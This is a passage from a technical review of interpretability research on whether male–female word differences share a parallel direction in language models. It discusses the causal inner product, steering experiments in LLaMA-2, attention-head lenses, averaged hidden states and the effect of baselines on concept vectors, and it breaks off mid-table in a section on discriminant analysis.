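Approximate parallelism depends on the choice of coordinates. Two vectors that don't lie on one line can have any cosine between −1 and 1, depending on the coordinates. If none of the 11 male–female differences is a linear combination of the others, some coordinates make all 11 almost parallel and others make them all perpendicular to each other. A cosine between these differences is informative only if the choice of coordinates doesn't depend on the male–female pairs.

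One reply is that training produces one particular set of numbers, and its angles are facts about that model even if other versions would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from them.

### The causal inner product

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, which determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the simplest, and others weight the coordinates differently. Park and colleagues choose one by requiring that concepts be perpendicular if they can vary independently, and they call such concepts causally separable. For example, gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't switch to French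 and to Russian at once.

An inner product that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular is a causal inner product. The one in the experiments is

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much their entries vary, and vary together, across the vocabulary. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which the tokens are widely spread. An equivalent procedure, known as whitening, first rescales the space so that the tokens spread equally in all directions and then uses the ordinary dot product.

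Suppose the first entry has a variance of 4 across the vocabulary, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The inner product then divides the first term by 4. For (2, 1) and (2, −1) it gives 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the vectors, whose cosine is 0.6, are perpendicular again. Doubling an entry quadruples its variance, so dividing by the variance cancels the effect of the doubling on the inner product. The method works for any other change of coordinates too.

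The inverse covariance matrix also turns a direction for tokens into a steering vector for hidden states. Let (2, 1) be the male-to-female direction and (2, −1) the English-to-French one. Adding (2, 1) to a hidden state would raise the score for French by 3, since (2, 1) · (2, −1) = 3. Multiplying (2, 1) by the inverse covariance gives (0.5, 1). Adding this vector instead raises the score for female words by 2 and leaves the score for French unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that any causal inner product converts token directions into steering vectors in this way, provided that enough separable concepts exist to span the space.

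Their argument for the covariance formula rests on three assumptions:

- A causal inner product exists.
- There are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, here 4,096, and their directions span the space.
- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. Learning that the word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

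Nobody has a list of 4,096 concepts that can each be varied without changing the others. Even with one, the assumptions would leave 4,096 numbers undetermined, one per concept, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason. They also chose to draw words uniformly from the vocabulary. Weighting words by how often they occur in text would give a different covariance, and the resulting angles would also not depend on the coordinates.

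They checked the third assumption for gender and English–French, and found the two uncorrelated across the vocabulary. But the covariance of those two quantities works out to

$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z = \langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C,$$

which is the inner product of the two directions. So the check repeats the finding that the directions are perpendicular and doesn't support it independently.

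### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues collected word pairs for 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy test set. The others included four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. Both words of a pair had to be single tokens, because LLaMA-2 has no single vector for a word it splits, such as "princess" ("prin" and "cess"). This left 11 pairs for male–female, within a range from 4 for pronouns and possessives (such as he–his) to 63 for plurals.

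For each concept, they held out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs, and projected the held-out pair's difference onto that average using the causal inner product. They also projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the average. For 26 concepts, including male–female, the true pairs aligned with the average substantially better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus–seats, which is some evidence that a concept can fail the test.

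Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, though. A poster on the same work, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, gives "chairs" minus "happy" and "volcano" minus "wrote" as examples, and these words differ in both part of speech and topic. Male-female pairs would beat this baseline even if male and female words merely formed two clusters, and Park and colleagues didn't use shuffled pairs to rule that out.

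The projections depend on the length of each difference as well as its angle, so they aren't comparable to the cosine of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues measured for ten gender pairs in word2vec.

If nearly all eleven held-out pairs lie well above the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The pairs are much weaker evidence of how widely the direction applies to other words, because the single-token rule selects common words, for which the theories in the previous section predict the best alignment. Some tokens are also ambiguous. LLaMA-2 uses the same token for the French word "est" and for part of "estuary" and "estrange", and Park and colleagues say that such cases add a lot of noise to their results.

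They also tested directions as probes on Wikipedia passages. The French-to-Spanish direction separated the hidden states of French passages from those of Spanish ones, as the theory predicts, and the male-to-female direction didn't. The male-to-female direction was only a control. The passages were chosen to contrast two languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether that direction separates texts about women from texts about men.

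### "Long live the" queen

For the steering test, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write texts that should continue with "king" and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next token. They then added the male-to-female steering vector to the last hidden state at strengths from 0 to 0.4. In all 15 texts, the odds of "queen" relative to "king" rose, while the odds of "King" relative to "king" hardly changed.

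They list the most likely tokens for three of the texts. These are the top two at three strengths:

| Text | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king, King | queen, Queen | queen, Queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king, em | em, r | queen, woman |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king, monarch | her, monarch | woman, queen |

"Em" and "r" begin words such as "emperor" and "ruler". In the second text, "queen" ranks first only at strengths of 0.3 or more, and in the third it never ranks first.

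How much of this could have turned out otherwise? The vector goes in after all the layers have run, so nothing remains but the dot products with the unembedding vectors. Adding αλ̄ to the hidden state gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) + \alpha\,\bar\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

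Only the first term depends on the text x. The second term, the effect of steering, is the same for all 15 texts, so they amount to one measurement. Since λ̄ is the inverse covariance times γ̄, the second term equals α times the causal inner product of γ̄ with queen − king. This is the quantity in the histograms, except that the steering vector comes from the average over all the pairs, with none held out.

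This matters if king–queen was one of the 11 pairs. The paper doesn't list them, but king–queen was probably among them, since both words are single tokens and the pair is the paper's example of a male–female pair. In that case, the average includes the same difference that the test measures.

By a rough calculation, this effect could multiply the odds of "queen" over "king" by more than 50,000 at a strength of 0.4, even if there were no male-to-female direction. After whitening, the squared length of a token's vector averages 4,096, so the difference between two unrelated tokens' vectors has a length of about 90. If the king–queen difference is about that long and all 11 differences are perpendicular, each still has a cosine of 0.30 with their average. The log-odds would then rise by 0.4 × 90 × 0.30, or about 11.

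Leaving king–queen out wouldn't make the test very demanding either. If the pairs had cosines of only 0.05 with one another, adding the average of 11 other pairs would still multiply the odds by more than 100, while a random vector of the same length would typically change them by a factor of less than 2. So steering can detect a slight shared direction, but a large change in the output doesn't imply that the pairs are closely aligned.

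The lists of top tokens are somewhat better evidence. Besides "queen", the vector raised "lady", "wife", "her" and "female". There is no reason to expect a vector containing only the king–queen difference and noise to favour these words. Some of them may also have been in the 11 pairs, so a fair test would be to count how many female words outside those pairs rise, and compare them with their male counterparts.

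### Perpendicular by default

The other main finding was that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, most are also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. For example, the contrast between common and rare words had large dot products with many unrelated concepts, and whitening shrank them. In Google's newer Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product didn't reflect the concepts' meaning, but the causal inner product did.

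Nguyen and Leng offer an explanation for LLaMA-2 in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). They found that the unembedding vectors in the model's chat versions spread almost equally in most directions, so whitening changes little. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because it uses the same vectors for input and output, which may give the origin of the space a meaning. A researcher who computed ordinary cosines in both models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same concepts.

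But we may learn little about concepts from finding that their directions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes almost all directions nearly perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the angles between them were before. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular anyway in a space with thousands of dimensions.

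Golechha and colleagues tested the point on Gemma-2B, using the methods of a follow-up by Park's team, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which had found perpendicular directions among concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". They got similar results when they filled the categories with unrelated objects, and when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Joy and sadness also came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

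This weakens the evidence that gender is independent of language or capitalisation in LLaMA-2, since any two unrelated lists of words would give an inner product close to zero. It also explains why steering towards "queen" did not affect "King" and "king".

The clusters of related concepts in Park and colleagues' results are more informative, but they too are partly mechanical, because the verb concepts share words with one another, as do the language concepts. For instance, add–adding and adding–adds both contain "adding", so their differences would have a cosine of about −0.5 even if the three words' vectors were random.

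The objection doesn't apply to the alignment of the male–female pairs. If anything, whitening would reduce that alignment. If whitening made all tokens perpendicular, queen − king and woman − man would be perpendicular too. Random unembedding vectors would give no alignment between held-out pairs with different words, so the histogram for male–female pairs still needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is a shared direction (or two clusters). Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a question about which inner product supports the claim that concepts are perpendicular. For gender, the size of the held-out cosines under both inner products would be more useful evidence.

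Golechha and colleagues also object to the definition, because a pair of tokens can differ in more than one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. These other differences average out over many pairs, but 11 pairs is a small sample.

### Beyond single tokens

Two later methods remove the restriction to single tokens. Nguyen and Leng take their differences from hidden states instead of unembedding vectors. Their method, SAND, runs the model on contrasting texts, subtracts one hidden state from the other, scales each difference to length one and adds them up:

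$$\hat\lambda \propto \sum_i \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{\lVert h_i^+ - h_i^-\rVert}.$$

If the differences scatter evenly around a central direction, as values in a bell curve scatter around their mean, this sum is the maximum likelihood estimate of that direction. In a second version, the lengths are measured after a whitening step. The contrasting texts can be any length, so the method also covers concepts that have no pair of tokens, such as truthfulness.

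Nguyen and Leng repeated the king–queen test on LLaMA-2-7B with Park and colleagues' word lists and 15 texts. They gave the model each word followed by a space and recorded the last-layer hidden state at the space. Adding the resulting male-to-female vector at the last layer moved the odds towards "queen", while adding a French-to-Spanish vector moved them very little.

This is better evidence than the original test, because the vector and the tokens it acts on come from different places. The output formula doesn't guarantee that the hidden state after "actress" differs from the one after "actor" in a direction that favours "queen" over "king". However, Nguyen and Leng don't report leaving king–queen out when they computed the vector, and a model that has just read "queen" may expect the word again.

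Principal component analysis, the other method in the comparison, moved the odds towards "king". It may still have found the direction, because the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary and someone has to choose which end counts as female.

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) also use unembedding vectors in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, but they represent a word as an ordered list of vectors, one per token. They found that, for most of the models they studied, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database. They call a word's list a frame if its vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. More than 99% of the words met this condition, which is unsurprising because each word has only a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions.

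The method compares two words by adding up the causal inner product of their first tokens, that of their second tokens, and so on. A concept such as "woman" is the average of the frames for its synonyms, and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a male-to-female concept. Comparing tokens by position preserves their order, but the method wouldn't match the "cess" of "princess", which is in second place, with a female ending in third place in a longer word.

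Words projected positively onto their own concepts, while random frames had projections near zero. But each word was included in the average for its concept, so even unrelated words would have positive projections. Valois and colleagues didn't test whether the male–female differences of longer words are parallel.

They did use the woman-minus-man concept to guide text. At each step, they took the model's k most likely tokens and picked the one whose hidden states best matched the concept. With Llama 3.1 70B, unguided text drifted towards "man", and guidance countered this more strongly as k increased. When the model described women, guidance towards "woman" emphasised biological traits, while guidance towards "male" emphasised leadership and social position. The direction therefore encodes stereotypes as well as gender, as the male-to-female direction in word embeddings does.

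Tests of the causal inner product on other models have mostly studied concepts other than gender. The follow-up by Park's team covered more than 900 concepts from WordNet in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) studied 28 contrasts between languages in three multilingual models and found them largely separable. That result needs to be compared with results for arbitrary word lists, for the reason Golechha and colleagues give. A stronger test for gender should be possible in models with larger vocabularies, because more female words may have a token of their own. Valois and colleagues put the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 300,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for LLaMA-2.

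## Are male–female differences parallel inside a language model's layers?

Male–female differences between hidden states share a direction, but they seem less parallel than the same differences in word2vec. They line up better after researchers filter out the parts of the hidden state that have little to do with meaning. The evidence is less direct than for word embeddings, because most studies score analogies or project words onto an average axis instead of reporting cosines between the differences.

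### One word, many hidden states

A word's hidden state depends on the sentence and the layer, so the angle between two male–female differences does too. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a linear formula could predict an athlete's sport from the model GPT-J's hidden state at the athlete's name, at different layers. This worked from layer 7 to layer 17, and then accuracy fell sharply. When they removed the words between the name and the sport, so that the model had to predict the sport right after the name, accuracy kept improving in later layers. They suggest that the later layers replace information about the current word with information about the next one. A late-layer difference between "king" and "queen" may therefore partly reflect which words tend to follow them.

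In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B could detect surface features of a text in early layers, but detected more abstract properties best in the middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that some directions may still persist across layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

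Hidden states also mix meaning with spelling, grammar and other information, which can hide a shared direction. Suppose each male–female difference consists of a shared gender part of length 1 and a part of length 2 specific to its pair, and all these parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two differences is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a filter shrinks the pair-specific parts to length 0.5 and leaves the gender part unchanged, the cosine rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

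### Filtering hidden states through attention heads

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built such a filter for Llama-2-7b from the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. Their earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), identified two kinds of heads that copy text. Token heads copy the exact tokens, and concept heads copy a word's meaning, even if the word spans several tokens.

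Two weight matrices, V and O, determine what a head reads from a hidden state and writes elsewhere. Multiplying a hidden state by OV therefore extracts the information that the head copies. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{h=1}^{80} O_h V_h .$$

They call this matrix the concept lens, and they made a token lens from the 80 strongest token heads in the same way. The test then had three steps:

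1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries, and record the hidden state at the word's last token.
2. Multiply the hidden state by L, or leave it as it is for comparison.
3. Compute, for example, Athens − Greece + China, and check whether the nearest word in the category is "Beijing".

Using the last token also covers words such as "princess", which the unembedding test had to leave out.

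For capital cities, accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens. The latter matched the model's own accuracy when Feucht and colleagues gave it five examples and asked for the answer. For word forms such as code–coding, the token lens worked better. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues put the improvement at about 30% to 80%.

The male–female pairs came from the family category of the word2vec test set, and each word followed the fixed phrase "Did you talk to her", as in "Did you talk to her uncle". The concept lens was more accurate than raw hidden states, the token lens, or a lens made from all the model's attention heads. Feucht and colleagues show the accuracies for this category only in charts.

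This is better evidence of parallel differences than a high score on the standard analogy test, because here the input words could count as answers, and the wrong answers were often input words. When input words are allowed, two differences of equal length must be within 60 degrees of each other for the answer to be right, as with word embeddings.

A cluster of male words and a cluster of female words wouldn't pass this test either. Suppose each word is at distance r from its cluster's centre, in a direction unrelated to the others. Then king − man + woman is about 1.4r from "woman" and 2r from "queen", so the nearest word is "woman", one of the inputs.

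However, the candidates were only the words in the same category. Guessing among the 46 words in the 23 male–female pairs would be right about 2% of the time, but a full vocabulary would include far more wrong answers.

Multiplying by L, like other changes of coordinates, can make differences look more parallel than they were. Feucht and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by choosing the heads for how they copy text, without using the analogy pairs. The lens built from all heads did worse in most categories, so the improvement doesn't come from just any combination of attention weights.

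These analogies depend on a fairly small part of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 components without losing accuracy. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) likewise suggests that models maintain many subspaces in parallel for different functions, and that simple vector operations work within them. Discriminant analysis, which the next section covers, is another way to remove distracting directions.

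### Averaging over thousands of sentences

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) accounted for context by averaging each word's vector over 6,000 sentences. They used Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs except Mary–John, which they dropped because they wanted to test the resulting direction on first names. For each remaining word, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and made another 3,000 by swapping it into its counterpart's sentences. Both words of a pair thus appeared in the same contexts, so the difference between their vectors doesn't come from men and women appearing in different kinds of sentences.

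An and colleagues then computed the principal axes of the differences in four models and used the first axis as the gender direction. To validate it, they trained classifiers to label 470 first names as female or male, using either the whole hidden state or only its dot product with the gender direction. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Model | Variance on first axis | Accuracy, whole hidden state | Accuracy, gender direction | Accuracy, random direction |
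|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 39.2% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

For ten pairs of random words in Llama-3.1-8B, the first axis had 17.7% of the variance, so the male–female pairs clearly share something. But their alignment is modest compared with the original ten pairs in word2vec, which had a mean cosine of 0.5. For nine differences of equal length, a share of 39.9% implies a mean cosine of at most 0.32, and the highest share in the table implies at most 0.35. The comparison is rough because An and colleagues didn't scale the differences to the same length.

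The first names are a good test of the direction because none of them was used to compute it. The direction, computed from pairs such as "she" and "he", sorted the names far better than a random direction did. It may still miss some of the information about gender in the hidden state, even though its accuracy was similar to that of a classifier using the whole hidden state. The classifier was trained on about 330 names, with 4,096 numbers per name in Llama-3.1-8B, so it probably fitted a lot of noise. That would also explain why a single number gave higher accuracy than the whole hidden state in two of the models.

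### Good analogies without internal parallelograms?

Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of the parallelogram theory reached a more negative conclusion about hidden states. They had six models complete 846 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", and measured how well each completion fitted a parallelogram by taking the cosine between B − A and D − C in GloVe. They also asked 390 people to rate how similar the two relations were on a seven-point scale. Completions with a higher cosine got better ratings, with a regression coefficient of 0.193.

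Liu and colleagues then computed the same cosines inside four of the models, at every fourth layer. They gave the models either each word alone or the whole analogy, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For single words, the coefficients combined across layers were only 0.033 to 0.094, and they were lower still for whole analogies. They conclude that there is little evidence that the models represent analogies as parallelograms internally, even though the models' answers fit the parallelogram.

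However, this tests whether the cosines predict people's ratings, not whether the differences are parallel. If every reasonable completion gave perfectly parallel differences, the cosine would always be 1 and couldn't predict which completions people prefer. Liu and colleagues also used raw hidden states, which did poorly in Feucht and colleagues' experiment too, and combining layers can hide a layer that does well. The result is still a reason not to infer a model's internal geometry from its answers. But it provides little evidence about gender, because the rated analogies covered 20 types of relation, such as cause and effect or part and whole, and none was male–female.

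### Adding a vector or multiplying by a matrix

If male–female differences are parallel, a model could turn "king" into "queen" by adding a fixed vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that models sometimes do this for other relations. They asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland and converted the hidden state into a next-token prediction after every layer. The top prediction was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The change came from the vector added by layer 19's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

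To test whether the vector was specific to Poland, Merullo and colleagues gave the model a nonsense text that repeated "table mug free China" and replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last few layers with the vector. The model's top prediction became "Beijing". Across all countries, the vector raised the capital's average rank from about 10th to about 3rd and made it the top prediction 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors succeeded 53.5% of the time at capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time at putting a verb into the past tense. In the larger GPT-J, capitalising worked well but the other two effects were weaker.

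Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as country and capital, and not in relations such as person and nationality, where many people share an answer. Male–female pairs are mostly one-to-one, so the mechanism could plausibly apply to them, but the researchers didn't test this. Feucht and colleagues speculate that the added vectors may be the same as the differences they found with the concept lens.

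Hernandez and colleagues tested a more general formula, the linear relational embedding:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b .$$

Here s is the hidden state at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in an intermediate layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer, such as "trumpet". The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The number β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the change in o. If βW is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula just adds the vector b to s. Otherwise, the step from s to o depends on s.

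The formula's score, called faithfulness, is how often it gives the same top token as the full model for new subjects. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. Adding a vector without the matrix scored lower.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the two parts of the formula separately on the BATS word pairs. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness in GPT-J, and adding b raised this only to 95%. For the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full formula 61%. Adding a vector without the matrix failed on word forms but did much better on relations of meaning. BATS classes male–female pairs such as actor–actress as encyclopedic, so one would expect the added vector to matter more for them, but the paper shows results for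 individual relations only in charts.

Their result for word forms can be reconciled with the 80% that Feucht and colleagues got from vector arithmetic, because the experiments compared different layers. Xia and Kalita, like Hernandez and colleagues, started from a middle layer and predicted the last one. Adding a single vector can work there only if the rest of the word's vector passes through the layers in between unchanged. Feucht and colleagues compared words at the same layer, where differences can be parallel even if no fixed vector leads from one layer to another. The success of a matrix also doesn't rule out that adding a fixed vector would work, as the rotations that Ethayarajh fitted to word embeddings showed.

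Hernandez and colleagues' relations include four about gender, which link first names, occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to "man" or "woman". These relations have only two possible answers, which makes them a different problem from getting from "king" to "queen". In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference can matter. They predicted the faithfulness of 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B from the text the model predicted after a neutral phrase about a subject, such as "France is known for", and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured faithfulness.

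The relation between names and gender was among the largest exceptions, with faithfulness 29 percentage points higher than predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the small number of answers. No name is known mainly for its gender, but the formula only has to distinguish between two options. The formula works much like a probe here, so its success doesn't show that male–female differences are parallel.

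The formula can still be used to find directions. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) inverts it to get one direction in the subject's hidden state for each answer. In Llama-2-7b, these directions identified the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier. For first names, subtracting the direction for "man" from the one for "woman" would give another candidate for a male-to-female direction.

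### What the rest of the sentence changes

Even if a model has such a direction at a given layer, the sentence may affect it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that models combine each word with its role in the sentence, such as subject or object. In this theory, a word's vector f and a role's vector r form a table of all the products of their entries, written f ⊗ r, and the sentence's hidden state is a linear function of the sum of these tables. Replacing "king" with "queen" as the subject then changes the sum by

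$$(f_{\text{queen}} - f_{\text{king}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}} .$$

The change is the same whatever the other words are, and the experiments support this for occupation words. In the sentence model ModernBERT, the vector differences between sentences with the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

In the theory, the cosine between the male-to-female change for a subject and the same change for an object equals the cosine between the two role vectors. If the role vectors are perpendicular, so are the two changes, at least before the final linear function. A model could then have one male-to-female direction for the subject of a sentence and another for the object. The theory also doesn't determine whether queen − king is parallel to woman − man, and the experiments didn't include male–female pairs.

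The sentence around a word can also move it along the gender direction. An and colleagues gave their four models texts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They compared the hidden state at the first "Jody", which comes before the occupation and so can't depend on it, with that at the second. They repeated this for 470 names and 28 occupations, using "person" as a neutral baseline.

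Occupations moved the names towards the gender that was more common among their biographies in a large online set. "Nurse", with 90.9% female biographies, moved "Jody" towards the female side, and "comedian", with 21.1%, moved it towards the male side. The model's answers to the question shifted in the same way. Names used by both men and women moved more than strongly male or female names, except in OLMo-7B.

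A sentence that moves both words of a pair equally doesn't change the difference between them, because the movement cancels when we subtract. But it may not cancel if ambiguous words move more, as the ambiguous names did. "Actor" can refer to a woman while "actress" can't refer to a man, so a sentence about a woman might move "actor" towards "actress" and shorten the difference. Averaging over many sentences, as An and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one of them.

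When no occupation was added, a name's position on the gender direction had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of Americans with that name who are female. An and colleagues also inserted the names into biographies and had the models predict each person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified dietitians more often when they had female names, and pastors when they had male names. Across occupations, such biases were moderately correlated with how strongly a name's position predicted the model's answer, but there were enough exceptions that An and colleagues don't consider the positions a reliable way to detect bias.

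## Do separately learned concept vectors differ by the same gender direction?

When researchers average the hidden states of male and female words over many sentences, the differences between the averages point in modestly similar directions, whatever baseline they subtract. Sparse autoencoders are less suitable for finding parallelograms, because an autoencoder can represent "queen" without having a vector for it. The largest recent studies of concept vectors didn't test gender, but they measured several effects that could make such a test misleading.

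### Two ways to get a vector for a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden states as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe the common design. For a hidden state x, an encoder computes a list of activations z, and a decoder adds up the dictionary's vectors in those amounts:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b .$$

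ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts everything except x so that the sum is close to x while most activations are zero. Researchers call the vectors d features, and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is most active. They don't choose the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder's dictionary may not include "king" and "queen".

The other method starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen. It averages the hidden states μ over texts about the concept and subtracts a baseline b, which removes what all the texts have in common:

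$$v_{\text{queen}} = \mu_{\text{queen}} - b .$$

The baseline varies between studies. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses the average over neutral sentences. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses the average over all the concepts in the study.

### What the baseline changes

The baseline has no effect on the parallelogram test, because it cancels when we subtract one concept vector from another:

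$$(\mu_{\text{queen}} - b) - (\mu_{\text{king}} - b) = \mu_{\text{queen}} - \mu_{\text{king}} .$$

Subtracting the same baseline from every concept vector can change the cosines between them. Suppose man is (1, 0), woman is (1, 1), king is (3, 0) and queen is (3, 1). The cosine between king and woman is 0.71. If we subtract (2, 0) from every vector, king becomes (1, 0) and woman becomes (−1, 1), so their cosine becomes −0.71. Both male-to-female differences are still (0, 1).

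The effect is large in real models too. Gangloff computed vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four language models. With general mathematical text as the baseline, the mean cosine between two concepts' vectors was 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model. With the average over all concepts as the baseline, it was about 0, as it must be when the vectors add up to zero. So a claim that "king" and "queen" have similar concept vectors means little unless we know the baseline.

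The cancellation fails if the two concepts have different baselines, or if we scale the concept vectors to length one before subtracting. In the example with baseline (2, 0), scaling moves queen to (0.71, 0.71) and woman to (−0.71, 0.71), while king and man stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two male-to-female differences become (−0.29, 0.71) and (0.29, 0.71), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. Such scaling is common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, scaled 500 concept vectors to length one before computing their principal axes. Scaling is fine for comparing the concepts, but a parallelogram test needs the unscaled vectors.

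### A search for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the language model Gemma-2-2b for "crystals", sets of four vectors that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid, which has only one pair of parallel sides. Their example of a trapezoid is the vectors for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern.

They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped the differences with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby points. If the same direction leads from male words to their female counterparts, the differences between those pairs should fall in the same cluster. Scaling the differences to length one beforehand lets the search find trapezoids as well, because only the directions then matter.

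The first search, among autoencoder features, found mostly noise, perhaps partly because there were so many comparisons. A dictionary with 16,000 features, the size that Li and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, has about 128 million pairs. If 50 of them were male–female pairs, they would account for about one in 2.5 million differences, and a clustering algorithm could easily miss them.

Li and colleagues also examined the model's hidden states for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. Most of these pairs were also far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids. One distraction was word length. At the model's earliest layer, the first principal axis of the differences between paired words' vectors mostly reflected how much longer one word's last token was than the other's. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about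 equally long, so the two steps from country to capital differ for a reason unrelated to capitals. Other distracting directions had no obvious meaning.

Word length could also have the opposite effect with male–female pairs, making their differences look more parallel than they are. "Woman", "queen", "actress" and "duchess" are all longer than their male counterparts, so a direction from shorter to longer words could be mistaken for part of a male-to-female direction. A careful test would include pairs of equal length, such as father–mother and his–her.

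To remove the distractions, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to find the direction of grammatical gender in Spanish. Here it works on the differences between words. One matrix, B, records how much the average difference varies from one relation to another, which counts as signal. Another, W, records how much the differences vary among pairs in the same relation, which counts as noise. The method keeps the directions w with the highest ratio of signal to noise:

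$$\frac{w^\top B\, w}{w^\top W\, w} .$$

After this projection, the differences for each relation formed much tighter clusters, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came much closer to forming a trapezoid. The clusters were easiest to separate in the middle layers. But Li and colleagues report no figure for male–female pairs. They mention man, woman, king and queen only to illustrate the idea, and note that several earlier papers found these four words form an inaccurate parallelogram.

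### Can the labels create the structure?

Discriminant analysis looks for directions in which pairs with the same label agree, and it can find them even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose we have four differences in a space with five dimensions:

| Difference | Label | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | male–female | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | male–female | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | country–capital | (0, 1) |
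| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | country–capital | (0, 1) |

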